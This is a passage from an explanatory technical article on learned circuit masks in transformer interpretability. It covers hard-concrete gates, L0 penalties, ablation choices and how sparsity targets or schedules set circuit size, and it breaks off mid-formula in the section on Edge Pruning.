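# Do L0 and hard-concrete sparsity penalties limit what a learned circuit mask can encode?

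## What is a learned circuit mask, and why limit its size?

A circuit is a small part of a trained neural network that can still perform a given task after researchers switch off everything else. Researchers can find a circuit by attaching a switch to every part of the network and using an optimisation procedure to choose which switches stay on. The full set of switches is called a learned circuit mask. Most such procedures add a penalty for each part that stays on, which keeps circuits small. This is called the L0 penalty, after the mathematical symbol for the number of non-zero entries in a list. It may or may not also limit how much information the choice of switches can hold.

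### Components, edges and circuits

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and converts the result into probabilities for the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the layers as components connected by a shared residual stream, which is the running sum of the original token vector and the output of every earlier component. Each component reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its output back. Attention heads move information between token positions, while MLP layers (small feed-forward networks of neurons) work on each position separately.

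Because the stream is a sum, the input to each component is the token vector y₀ plus the outputs y₁, y₂, … of the components before it. Component i therefore computes yᵢ = fᵢ(y₀ + y₁ + … + yᵢ₋₁). A researcher can change one term of this sum for one component without changing it for the others. Each such term is an edge, a connection that carries one component's output into a later component's input.

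The example throughout is the choice between "he" and "she" after a name. Given "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't", GPT-2 Small, a language model with 117 million parameters, predicts "he". If the name is "Sarah", the correct continuation is "she". *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes a circuit for this behaviour. An attention head and the MLP in the first layer process the name. Two heads in higher layers then carry the result to an unexpected place, the position of the word "is", and two late heads read it from there and produce the matching pronoun.

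Researchers choose what counts as a part. Conmy and colleagues divided GPT-2 Small into about 32,000 edges for one task. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, put switches on single weights, neurons or larger blocks. Here, a "unit" is whatever one switch, or gate, controls. If a mask keeps k of the N units it could keep, its sparsity, the share removed, is 1 − k/N.

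*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the common definition of a circuit as a subgraph that is sufficient to produce a behaviour. Some researchers also require the circuit to be necessary. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) also delete the circuit from the full model and check that performance on the task collapses. DiscoGP, which *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies to speech models, includes necessity in its training objective by training the rest of the model to perform badly without the circuit.

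### What replaces a removed unit

When a mask removes a unit, the components that read from it still require an input, so ablation replaces the unit's activation with another value. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the unit's average activation over some body of text, and altered-prompt ablation uses the unit's activation from a second run of the model on a slightly different prompt.

Suppose a head writes 6 into the residual stream after a girl's name and 4 after a boy's, and the prompts are split evenly between the two. On a prompt about Sarah, zero ablation replaces the 6 with 0, a value the head never produces, which removes both the constant part of the signal and the gender information. Mean ablation replaces the 6 with 5, which removes only the gender information. Substituting the head's output from an altered prompt about Evan gives 4, a normal value that carries the wrong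 gender. For this task, Conmy and colleagues instead used a neutral altered prompt, "That person is a really great friend, isn't".

They generally prefer altered prompts because, they argue, zeros and means push activations too far from anything the model would produce. The choice greatly affects their results. They scored methods by how well the recovered edges matched circuits worked out by hand, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On a task about completing year ranges, mask training scored 0.806 with altered prompts and 0.163 with zeros. But on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, their own search algorithm recovered the exact circuit with zeros and did poorly with altered prompts. A mask therefore has to be interpreted together with the ablation used, since the same gates may pick out nothing useful under a different one.

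Faithfulness, the closeness of the circuit's behaviour to the full model's, also needs a stated metric. A common choice is KL divergence, which measures the gap between two probability distributions and is zero when they are identical. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) reports a he/she circuit for GPT-2 Small with 99.79% of the edges removed. The circuit favours the right pronoun on average, with a logit difference (the log-probability of the right pronoun minus that of the wrong one) of 0.97, but its accuracy is only 55%, and its top prediction matches the full model's on 64% of prompts.

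### Setting all the gates together

An older way to find a circuit is to test units one at a time. ACDC, the search algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, starts at the output and works backwards. At each edge it substitutes the ablated activation, measures the rise in KL divergence from the full model, and permanently removes the edge if the rise is below a threshold. The result for one edge therefore depends on which edges ACDC has already removed. If two heads each carry the gender of the name and either is enough, removing the first changes nothing, so ACDC discards it and then has to keep the second. Conmy and colleagues built a toy transformer with this kind of redundancy, and ACDC kept only one of the two inputs.

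Mask training adjusts every gate at once:

1. Freeze the model's weights and give each of the N units a gate z between 0 and 1.
2. Run the model on a batch of prompts, with each unit sending z times its normal activation plus (1 − z) times its ablated one.
3. Compute a loss, either the error on the task or the divergence from the full model's output, and add the L0 penalty.
4. Adjust all the gates by gradient descent and repeat, typically for thousands of steps.
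5. Round every gate to 0 or 1.

The gates usually follow the hard-concrete distribution, which produces random values that can be exactly 0 or exactly 1 and still lets gradients through.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared the two approaches on a task where GPT-2 Small must work out which of two people received an object. With 200 examples and 96.6% of edges removed, ACDC took 18,783 seconds and reached a KL divergence of 0.92, while their trained mask took 2,756 seconds and reached 0.25. The gap was much narrower on the he/she task, which they suggest is simple enough not to need a search over combinations. *S^3martCirc* (2026) likewise credits optimised masks with capturing interactions between components better than patching does, but notes that most of them show which components matter, not how they contribute. Joint training doesn't guarantee completeness either. In the toy model with two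 redundant inputs, the trained mask also kept just one of them, along with several nodes that did not belong in the circuit.

The loss in step 3 can compare the masked model's output with the full model's output or with the correct answer. Bhaskar and colleagues use the full model's output, so where that model wrongly gives "he" the higher probability, the loss is lower if the masked model does too. Cao and colleagues and Gao and colleagues use task error, which rewards the correct answer whether or not the full model would have given it. A mask that keeps every unit already minimises the first loss, so only the penalty pushes the optimiser to remove units. With task error, removing a unit can itself lower the loss if that unit pushes towards the wrong pronoun.

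### Two reasons to keep the mask small

People need to be able to read a circuit, which is easier when it is small. Gao and colleagues found a circuit for closing a quotation in Python code that can be drawn in full, with 12 nodes and 9 edges. They spent about a researcher-day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand. Bhaskar and colleagues found a circuit in CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model, that keeps 1,041 of 3.9 million edges, and they could explain only fragments of it. They printed the poorly performing he/she circuit above because the better ones were too unwieldy to plot. A large circuit is almost impossible to explain, but small size doesn't guarantee an explanation, and Gao and colleagues call it "only a proxy for interpretability".

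The other reason comes from probing, the practice of training a small classifier on a model's internal activations to see whether they encode, say, parts of speech. A flexible classifier can learn the task by itself, and its accuracy then reveals little about the model. Cao and colleagues proposed a mask as a less flexible instrument, since it can only subtract from what is there and has far fewer free parameters. They tested this by resetting the model's internal weights to random values. In labelling grammatical dependencies the mask scored 86.9 on the trained model and 54.3 on the reset one, where a standard classifier scored 76.7 and 54.1. So the mask found more in the trained model and about as much in the reset one. (They trained an output layer alongside the mask, so the mask does not deserve all the credit or blame for these scores.)

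Cao and colleagues measured the complexity of their masks by counting one bit for every gate, on or off. They varied complexity by tying many weights to one gate, going down to 72 gates for the whole model. The L0 penalty doesn't change this measure, because it acts on the number of gates that stay on (k), not the total number of gates (N).

A toy example with four units, A, B, C and D, each with its own gate, shows how the quantities differ. A mask that keeps two units has six possibilities: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. A mask that keeps one has four: A, B, C and D. The capacity of the choice, or the most information it could carry, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities.

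| Units kept (k) | Possible masks | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 2.58 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 |

With four gates, cutting the circuit from three units to two makes it easier to read but gives the optimiser more masks to choose from. Cutting it from two to one reduces both the circuit's size and the number of possible masks. Real circuits keep far fewer than half of the available units, and in that range a smaller k does mean fewer possible masks, but the number also depends on how many gates there are. With eight gates instead of four, there are 28 possible masks that keep two units, rather than six, and the penalty on each is the same as before.

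The central question is whether an L0 penalty limits the information in a mask or only the number of units it keeps. If it limits only the number, a small circuit could still be largely a product of the mask's training.

### Locating, memorising and assembling

A mask may score well on he/she prompts in several ways. It may *locate* a mechanism the full model already uses, with gates that leave open the path carrying gender from the name to the pronoun. It may *memorise* the training names, because some of the model's thousands of units happen to push towards "she" on those names and the optimiser keeps them, even though they don't help with any other name. Or it may *assemble* a rule that the full model never uses, by leaving on a combination of units that together pick the right pronoun for new names as well.

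Testing on held-out prompts reveals whether a mask has memorised its training examples. Bhaskar and colleagues trained their he/she masks on 150 examples and tested them on 378 others, noting that earlier work had evaluated circuits on the same examples used to find them. Held-out prompts don't reveal whether a mask has assembled a new rule instead of locating an existing one, because an assembled rule generalises too. Cao and colleagues cite evidence that masks can assemble rules. In that work, Mallya and colleagues got a network trained to classify photographs to perform new tasks by learning only a binary mask over its weights. Conmy and colleagues scrambled a transformer's weights, which destroyed whatever mechanism it had, and then trained masks to imitate the original. The masks did clearly worse than on the intact network, but with zero ablation they still made some progress, even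 though there was no mechanism left to locate.

To tell whether a mask has located a mechanism or assembled one, researchers have to go back to the full model. For the he/she circuit, they checked that the heads attend to the name and to the word "is" when the model runs with nothing removed. Bhaskar and colleagues deleted each edge of a circuit from the circuit and, separately, from the full model, then compared the damage. On all four of their tasks, edges that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit, which is decent evidence of locating, but some edges mattered slightly to the circuit and not at all to the model. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a February 2026 post that repeated the work of Gao and colleagues with pronoun prompts such as "when leo ran to the beach, he", gives more reason for doubt. The headings that LessWrong (Curated & Popular)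 (2026) lists for its audio version include low task loss on a nonsense task and nodes that play different roles once the rest of the model is removed.

Even a mask that locates a real mechanism contains some arbitrary detail. Bhaskar and colleagues trained masks from 12 random starting points on each of three tasks, including he/she. Sparsity and KL divergence barely changed between runs, but any two masks typically shared only 50 to 70% of the edges that either one kept. Bayat Makou, Niu and Dutta (2026) also repeated their runs and concluded in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that each run of a discovery method finds one of a class of equally valid circuits. Some of a mask's bits therefore reflect the random seed and carry no information about the training examples or the model's mechanism.

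## How does the hard-concrete gate let gradient descent minimise a count?

For each parameter, gradient descent computes a slope, which is how fast the loss changes as the parameter changes, and then moves the parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose four gates have the values 1, 0.7, 0.2 and 0, so the count of non-zero gates is 3. Lowering the third gate from 0.2 to 0.001 leaves the count at 3. The count drops to 2 only when the gate reaches exactly 0. The slope of the count is zero everywhere except at that jump, where it doesn't exist, so gradient descent can't use it to lower the count. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) note in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* that on/off gates add a second source of the same problem, because a function that outputs only 0 or 1 also has to jump.

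Trying every mask is infeasible because N gates allow 2^N masks. For the roughly 32,000 edges of GPT-2 Small, that number has about 9,600 digits.

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) found a way around this in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*. They wanted to shrink networks and curb overfitting, so they trained the gates together with the weights. Circuit finders use gates that work in the same way, but train only the gates.

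### From a count to a probability

The hard-concrete method makes each gate random and minimises the average number of non-zero gates. Suppose gate j is 1 with probability πⱼ and 0 otherwise. The average count is then π₁ + π₂ + … + π_N, which varies smoothly with the probabilities. Lowering one probability by 0.01 lowers the average count by 0.01.

That settles the penalty, but the rest of the loss still depends on running the model with a randomly sampled mask of zeros and ones, and gradients can't pass back through the sampling. Louizos and colleagues considered three existing remedies. REINFORCE runs the model with sampled masks and raises the probability of gate settings that gave a low loss. Its gradients are right on average but very noisy. The straight-through estimator ignores the jump between 0 and 1 when it computes the gradient, which makes the gradient biased. The concrete distribution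 replaces each binary gate with a continuous random number between 0 and 1. This lets gradients pass, but the number never equals 0, so no unit switches off completely during training. Louizos and colleagues proposed stretching the range of that number slightly beyond 0 and 1, then setting anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1.

De Cao and colleagues later compared hard-concrete gates with REINFORCE. They trained masks to find the fewest words a sentiment classifier needs to make the same prediction, using sentences short enough to find the true optimum by exhaustive search. Hard-concrete gates reached the optimum on 33% of sentences and REINFORCE on 9%. Both methods kept a similar number of words.

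### Building the gate

Each gate has one learned parameter, written log α. Raising it makes the gate more likely to be open. A fixed number β, the temperature, controls how strongly the samples gather at the two ends. On every training step the procedure is as follows, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid function:

1. Draw u uniformly between 0 and 1 and turn it into noise, L = log(u/(1 − u)). The noise is 0 when u is ½ and can take any positive or negative value.
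2. Compute the binary concrete sample s = σ((L + log α)/β), which lies strictly between 0 and 1.
3. Stretch it to a wider interval (γ, ζ) with s̄ = s(ζ − γ) + γ.
4. Clamp it: z = min(1, max(0, s̄)).

Louizos and colleagues used γ = −0.1, ζ = 1.1 and β = 2/3 in their experiments, so the stretch is s̄ = 1.2s − 0.1. These values have become a convention. *DPMA* (2026), which compresses mixture-of-experts models, and *CLOSURE* (2026), which looks for anomalies in time series, both use all three. For a gate with log α = 0, four draws give:

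| u | Sample s | Stretched s̄ | Gate z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | −0.06 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 1.06 | 1 |

Without the stretch, the sample would always lie strictly between 0 and 1, and the clamp would have no effect. The noise u doesn't depend on log α, so once u is drawn, z is an ordinary function of log α, and gradient descent can use the derivative of z with respect to log α for that draw. Lowering β towards 0 turns the gate back into a random choice between 0 and 1 and removes the slope.

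### What one gate costs

The penalty requires the probability that z is not zero. The derivation takes four lines:

- z is above 0 exactly when s̄ is, which means s > −γ/(ζ − γ).
- Undoing the sigmoid on both sides turns this into (L + log α)/β > log(−γ/ζ).
- Rearranging gives L > β log(−γ/ζ) − log α.
- The probability that L is at most c is σ(c), because L ≤ c exactly when u ≤ σ(c), and u is uniform.

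Therefore P(z ≠ 0) = σ(log α − β log(−γ/ζ)), and the expected L0 is the sum of these probabilities over all N gates. Training minimises the model's loss plus λ times this sum, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. (λ may itself change during training.)

With the usual constants, β log(−γ/ζ) is ⅔ × log(1/11), or about −1.60, so a gate adds σ(log α + 1.60) to the expected count of nonzero gates. By the same reasoning, the gate is exactly 1 with probability σ(log α − 1.60). A gate with log α = 0 is exactly 0 on 17% of draws, exactly 1 on another 17% and somewhere between on 66%, so it adds 0.83 to the expected count. The last column below gives the gate's value when the noise is switched off.

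| log α | Exactly 0 | Between | Exactly 1 | Cost | Without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 80% | 19% | 1% | 0.20 | 0 |
| −2 | 60% | 37% | 3% | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 17% | 66% | 17% | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 3% | 37% | 60% | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 1% | 19% | 80% | 0.99 | 1 |

The penalty on a gate is the share of draws on which the gate is open. *CLOSURE* warns against reading it as confidence that an edge is real. An open gate can also have no effect, for instance when a unit's activation happens to equal the value that would replace it, yet it is penalised as much as any other open gate.

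The sum can also weight some gates more than others. When Louizos and colleagues put one gate on a whole neuron, they multiplied its penalty by the number of weights it controlled. In a small digit-recognition network, each gate on an input controlled 300 weights and each gate on the last hidden layer only 10. Training with a single λ removed 565 of the 784 inputs and none of the 100 neurons in the last hidden layer. Circuit finders usually count each unit once, whatever its size. This also affects what gets removed, because in a mask with gates on both heads and neurons, a head adds no more to the penalty than a neuron.

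### How a gate opens and closes

Two slopes act on each log α. The penalty's slope is λp(1 − p), where p is the probability that the gate is non-zero, and it always pushes the gate towards closing. The push is strongest at p = ½. It is 0.14λ at log α = 0 but only 0.01λ at log α = 3, so the penalty pushes weakly on a gate that is already firmly open. Bhaskar and colleagues use the Adam optimiser, which reduces this difference by rescaling each parameter's steps.

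The slope from the model's loss can push the gate open or closed. In the pronoun example with mean ablation, raising z moves the head's output on a prompt about Sarah from 5 towards 6. If that makes "she" more likely, the slope pushes the gate open. If a head writes exactly its mean on every prompt, its gate gets no slope from the loss, and the penalty alone gradually closes it.

This second slope reaches log α only when the draw lands strictly between 0 and 1, because the clamp is flat outside that range. A gate at log α = −3 gets a gradient from the loss on about one draw in five. Louizos and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient becomes sparse but don't expect trouble, since ordinary neural networks have many units with flat regions. The noise also lets training correct early mistakes. A gate at log α = −3 still opens partially on some draws, and if the unit turns out to help, log α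 rises. Without noise, the gate would sit at 0 on every step, get no gradient from the loss, and never reopen.

### The same gate in different papers

Published versions of the gate differ. Bhaskar and colleagues print the sample as s = σ((1/β)·log(u/(1 − u)) + log α) and set 1/β to 2/3. Read literally, this multiplies the noise by 2/3 and leaves log α unscaled, whereas the original divides both by β = 2/3, which multiplies them by 3/2. The same derivation then gives P(z ≠ 0) = σ(1.5 × (log α + 2.40)). A gate with log α = 0 adds 0.97 to the penalty instead of 0.83, and it takes an intermediate value on about 95% of draws instead of 66%. The temperature is meant to push samples towards 0 and 1, but here they gather in the middle. The printed formula may be a misprint. The code of Captum, a software library for interpreting models, scales the noise and log α together, as in the original.

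*Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* describes DiscoGP as using smooth binary concrete samples and approximating the size of the mask by the sum of σ(log α) over its gates. Each term is the probability that a gate's sample exceeds ½, so a gate with log α = 0 adds 0.5 to the sum. A penalty strength from one paper therefore can't be carried over to another without checking the formula, even if both papers call the term L0.

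### From random gates to a fixed mask

After training, Louizos and colleagues replace the random gate with a noise-free one, ẑ = min(1, max(0, σ(log α)(ζ − γ) + γ)), and multiply the weights by it. With the usual constants, this gate is exactly 0 when log α is below −2.40 and exactly 1 when it is above 2.40. *CLOSURE* points out that its value generally differs from the random gate's average during training. At log α = −3, for example, the noise-free gate is 0, while the random gate averages about 0.06.

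The expected count can also be far from k, the number of units the final mask keeps, because the training penalty is an average over random masks. A gate at log α = −3 still adds 0.20 to the expected count. If all 32,000 edges of GPT-2 Small had gates at that setting, the expected count would be about 6,300, but the final, noise-free mask would keep no edges.

Gates in the middle of the range still need rounding to 0 or 1. Bhaskar and colleagues take the average of all the gate values as the share of edges to keep, and search for the threshold that keeps exactly that share. If four gates end at 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, their average is 0.5, so the procedure keeps two and the threshold falls between 0.4 and 0.5. In their runs it usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding moves the second gate in this example from half strength to full strength and cuts off the third and fourth, both of which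 were passing some signal. The more gates end near 0 or 1, the less this matters. (Intermediate values can themselves hold information, which a count of kept units ignores.)

### Why not penalise the size of the gates?

The L1 penalty, which is the sum of the gate values, is much simpler and also has a usable slope. It adds 0.1 for a gate at 0.1 and 1 for a gate at 1, while L0 adds 1 for both.

L1 can drive gates to exactly 0, but its slope is the same for every open gate, so it also shrinks the gates the circuit needs, and they tend to settle below full strength. L1 also penalises two units at half strength the same as one unit at full strength, although someone who has to read the circuit would much prefer one. L0 penalises the pair twice as much as the single unit.

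Another reason to treat all non-zero gates alike, given by De Cao and colleagues, is that any non-zero value lets information through. If a gate scales a head's output to a tenth, the output still differs between Sarah and Evan, and later layers may amplify the difference.

The expected L0 of a hard-concrete gate sits between the two extremes. Moving log α from 2 to 0 lowers the noise-free gate from 0.96 to 0.50, which would reduce an L1 penalty by 0.46. It reduces expected L0 by only 0.14, because the gate is still nonzero on most draws. The large reductions come only when the gate starts to be exactly 0 on most draws.

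### A hard step with a made-up slope

The main alternative uses no noise and keeps every gate at exactly 0 or 1 throughout training. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI prune their weight-sparse models this way. Each node has a learned parameter τ between −1 and 1, and a step function opens the gate if τ is positive and closes it otherwise. The model therefore always runs with an actual circuit, and k is an actual count. In the backward pass, which computes the slopes, they use the slope of a sigmoid in place of the step's. They compare this surrogate gradient to the straight-through estimator.

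*Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026), which trains small sparse additions to a language model, writes such a gate as m + m̃ − m̃. Here m is the hard 0-or-1 mask, m̃ is a smooth version of it, and the software treats the second m̃ as a constant when it computes gradients. The two smooth terms cancel in the forward pass and leave m, but only the first m̃ has a slope in the backward pass. Without m̃, only the selected units would receive any gradient, and there would be no direct signal that an unselected unit should replace one of them.

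Gao and colleagues minimise the task error plus a small coefficient times k. Their search for good settings starts with a coefficient of 0.0001, at which 1,500 nodes add a penalty of 0.15, equal to the task loss they usually aim for. It starts with τ near 0.1, so all the gates begin open. At the initial sigmoid temperature of 1, the surrogate slope is 0.25 at τ = 0 and 0.20 at τ = ±1. The penalty therefore pushes nearly equally on every gate, including firmly open ones, whereas the hard-concrete penalty pushes only weakly on those.

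They call the gradient "biased", and a toy case shows what that can mean. Let the loss be (z − 0.4)², so that the model would do best with the unit at 40% strength. The loss is 0.16 with the gate closed (z = 0) and 0.36 with it open (z = 1), so closed is better. But the slope is −0.8 at z = 0, which pushes the gate to open, and 1.2 at z = 1, which pushes it to close. The parameter τ moves back and forth across 0, and the gate flips each time. The step function approximates the slope, whereas a hard-concrete gate approximates the values that the model runs with. In this case, the hard-concrete gate's samples can gather around 0.4, which gives a low training loss that is lost when the gate is rounded to 0 or 1.

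Using the step function, Gao and colleagues found much smaller circuits, at every loss target, than they got by ranking nodes with a gradient-based importance score. That comparison doesn't show whether the step function works better than hard-concrete gates. They ran 256 pruning jobs for each model and task to tune the settings, and the early rounds gave poor results. After training, they searched again for the k that exactly met the loss target, which was sometimes far from the k that training had produced. They also rescaled and shifted the circuit's final outputs to correct poor calibration, and say it's unclear whether that is principled.

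A third approach keeps the gates binary and random, and uses an unbiased estimator of the gradient. *L0-ARM* takes this approach and reports stronger pruning than hard-concrete gates at almost the same accuracy. Those results are for network compression, where the weights are trained along with the gates.

### What the penalty was derived to measure

Louizos and colleagues also connect their L0 penalty to information. They start from a standard Bayesian objective that penalises the trained network for departing from a prior distribution. The Bayesian penalty has two parts. The first covers the gates and grows as each gate's probability of being open moves away from its prior value. The second covers the kept weights and measures how much information each weight's value holds about the training data.

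To get from there to L0, they assume that every kept weight holds the same amount of information, λ nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and drop the part for the gates. This leaves λ times the expected number of kept weights. They add that anyone interested in the gates' uncertainty should put the dropped part back.

In circuit finding, the model's weights are frozen, so only the gates can absorb information from the prompts used to train the mask. The derivation leaves out the part of the objective that accounted for the gates, so the original argument that L0 limits information doesn't transfer to a mask over a frozen model. Penalising k may still restrict the choice of gates, but that needs a separate argument.

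### How the gate came into interpretability

Researchers had used hard-concrete gates for compression, and around 2020 they began using them for interpretability, before anyone used them to find circuits in language models. DiffMask, a method by De Cao and colleagues, applies the gates to the words of a text or to a model's hidden states. A small classifier takes the hidden states of BERT, an early transformer, as input and predicts which words are unnecessary to the model's output. A learned vector replaces each dropped word, and training minimises the number of words kept while holding the change in the model's output below a set margin.

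Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking*, came closer to today's circuit masks. Their method, GraphMask, gates the edges of a graph neural network, which passes messages between connected points such as the words in a syntax tree. The network's weights stay frozen, and a learned vector replaces the message on each dropped edge. They preferred hard-concrete gates to REINFORCE because the gradient has lower variance, and to straight-through estimators because it is unbiased. The gradient is unbiased for the loss averaged over random gates, which isn't quite the loss of the final rounded mask.

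Both papers found that minimising a count too well can give the wrong explanation. De Cao and colleagues trained a small model to decide whether a list of digits contains more 8s than 1s. An exhaustive search for the smallest part of the list that gave the same answer kept a single 8, even though the model had counted all the 8s and 1s in the full list. They call this hindsight bias.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues measured the effect on a similar task, in which a graph network compares the numbers of edges of two colours. They scored how well each method recovered the edges the network used, with 100 being perfect. Exhaustive search scored 28.6 and hard-concrete gates trained separately on each example scored 41.2, because both discarded most of the relevant edges. A single classifier, trained across many examples to set the gates from the network's hidden states, scored 99.4. Both trained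 versions used the same gates and L0 penalty, so the improvement came from restricting how the gates could be chosen.

That restriction partly applies to a circuit mask. The mask uses one fixed set of gates for every prompt in a task, so it can't use a different shortcut for each prompt. It can still drop a unit that the full model relies on if a smaller set of units gives nearly the same outputs across the training prompts.

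## How do penalties, targets and schedules set the final size?

The hard-concrete gate lets gradient descent reduce the number of open units, but researchers must decide how far to reduce it. They can fix λ, the strength of the penalty, and accept whatever size training produces. They can choose a target sparsity and let λ change until the mask reaches it. Or they can choose a target loss and look for the smallest circuit that achieves it. They also choose when the penalty starts during training, which may affect what the mask learns as well as its size.

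### A fixed price per unit

When λ is fixed, every open unit adds λ to the training loss, so training tends to keep a unit if removing it would raise the model's loss by more than λ. The final size is roughly the number of such units, which nobody knows in advance. That number also changes during training, because the effect of removing a unit depends on which others are open. For example, removing a head that carries gender to the word "is" no longer raises the model's loss once every head that reads from that position has closed.

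Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, trained an image classifier with hard-concrete gates at many values of λ. As λ increased across several orders of magnitude, over 80% of the gates stayed active, and then the share suddenly dropped below 40%. They trained the weights along with the gates, so a mask over a frozen model may respond differently.

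Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, needed seven full training runs to find, by trial and error, a λ that left about half of one network's gates active. The first two runs used values of λ that left 25% and 85% of the gates active. The next five each split the remaining range of λ, and the last came within a percentage point of 50%.

The same λ can also penalize open gates very differently from one setup to another. Cao and colleagues divide the expected number of open gates by N, the total number of gates, before multiplying it by λ. At their usual λ of 1, closing one gate therefore lowers the penalty by 1/N. With one gate per neuron, BERT has 55,296 gates, so closing one lowers the penalty by about 0.000018. With one gate per weight, it has 42 million gates, and the reduction is 768 times smaller.

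Other training settings can matter as much as λ. Gallego-Posada and colleagues report that Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019) could not use L0 penalties to make residual networks, a common type of image model, sparse without badly damaging their accuracy. Gallego-Posada and colleagues succeeded with the same kind of gate after raising the gates' learning rate and exempting the gates from weight decay, a separate penalty on large weights. Only the first change is relevant to a circuit mask, since the model's weights are frozen. Bhaskar and colleagues use a learning rate of 0.8, high enough for log α to go from fully closed to fully open in about six steps.

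### Sizes that no price can reach

Suppose a model has four units that matter for the he/she task. The first reads the name, the second carries its gender to the word "is", the third turns it into a pronoun, and the fourth lowers the loss slightly. The first three form a chain, so they lower the loss little until all three are open. The table gives the lowest possible loss at each size k, then the total after adding the penalty λk for four values of λ.

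| Units kept (k) | Lowest loss | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.19 | λ = 0.21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | **0.70** |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.13 | **0.25** | **0.67** | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.08 | **0.12** | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

Bold marks the lowest total in each column. The best mask has three units for any λ between 0.02 and 0.20, so changing λ within this tenfold range has no effect. Just above 0.20, the best mask is empty, and no value of λ gives a mask with one or two units.

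On a plot of the lowest loss against k, the mask with the lowest total is at the first point that a straight line of slope −λ touches as it rises from below. That point must be on the lower edge of the points' convex hull, which is shaped like a string pulled tight beneath them. Here the edge runs straight from k = 0 to k = 3 and passes below the points for one and two units, so the line never touches either of them first.

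Ramirez and colleagues prove the same result for a smooth curve. They minimise cos x while keeping sin x below some level, with x between 0 and π/2. If sin x stands for size and cos x for loss, the trade-off curve is a quarter circle that bulges outwards. A penalty coefficient below 1 gives the largest possible size, and a coefficient above 1 gives zero. No coefficient puts the minimum at a size in between, even though every such size is possible.

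Circuits are likely to have such gaps, because a path through a network often does nothing until it is complete. The gaps may not matter to someone who only wants to read the circuit, since the table's one- and two-unit masks barely beat guessing. They matter more to someone who wants to compare two masks of equal size, or to cap a mask's capacity by choosing k. Gradient descent doesn't always find the lowest total, so a real run may stop at a size that the argument rules out, but setting λ is not a way to choose that size.

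### Raising the price until the mask is small enough

Gallego-Posada and colleagues instead set a limit on the expected share of active gates and let λ change during training. After each step, they add a small multiple of the violation (the expected share minus the limit) to λ, which can't fall below zero. If every gate is active and the limit is 30%, the violation is 0.7, so a multiple of 0.01 raises λ by 0.007. λ keeps rising while the share is above the limit, which strengthens the penalty until gates close, and falls when the share is below the limit. This is gradient ascent on λ alongside gradient descent on the other trained parameters, and λ is called a Lagrange multiplier.

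The method kept expected shares close to the set limits on a large image classifier. Limits of 90, 70, 50 and 30% produced expected shares of 90.4, 70.8, 50.2 and 30.3%, without any search over penalty strengths.

Plain ascent can overshoot the limit because λ is a running total of past violations. When the mask first meets the limit, λ is still high, so the penalty keeps closing gates that the limit would allow to stay open. This made a small digit-recognition network with a 30% limit sparser than necessary. Gallego-Posada and colleagues fixed the problem by resetting λ to zero whenever the mask meets the limit. Another remedy is a proportional-integral (PI) controller, which responds to the current violation as well as the total, so the penalty weakens as the mask nears the limit. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) applies one to hard-concrete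 gates, reusing a step size that worked well for plain ascent.

A PI controller can also reach sizes that fixed penalty weights miss. On the quarter-circle problem, plain gradient ascent never converges, but Ramirez and colleagues found the correct solution at every constraint level they tested once they used a PI controller with enough damping.

A limit on the number of units can keep units that a penalty would remove. Gallego-Posada and colleagues point out that, among masks within the limit, their method favours the one with the lowest training loss, whatever its size. In the table, a limit of four units gives four, because the last one lowers the loss from 0.10 to 0.08. If that gain comes from a few names in the training prompts, the extra unit has allowed the mask to memorise them. A penalty of 0.05 per unit would have removed it. A limit therefore gives direct control over k, but does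 not encourage masks smaller than the limit.

Ramirez and colleagues recommend constraints for requirements that have a definite threshold and penalties for preferences that don't. Circuit size looks more like a preference, since nobody knows beforehand how many units a mechanism needs. Constraints make more sense when the aim is to compare circuits at the same k.

### Edge Pruning's moving target

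Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, minimises the KL divergence from the full model plus

λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²,

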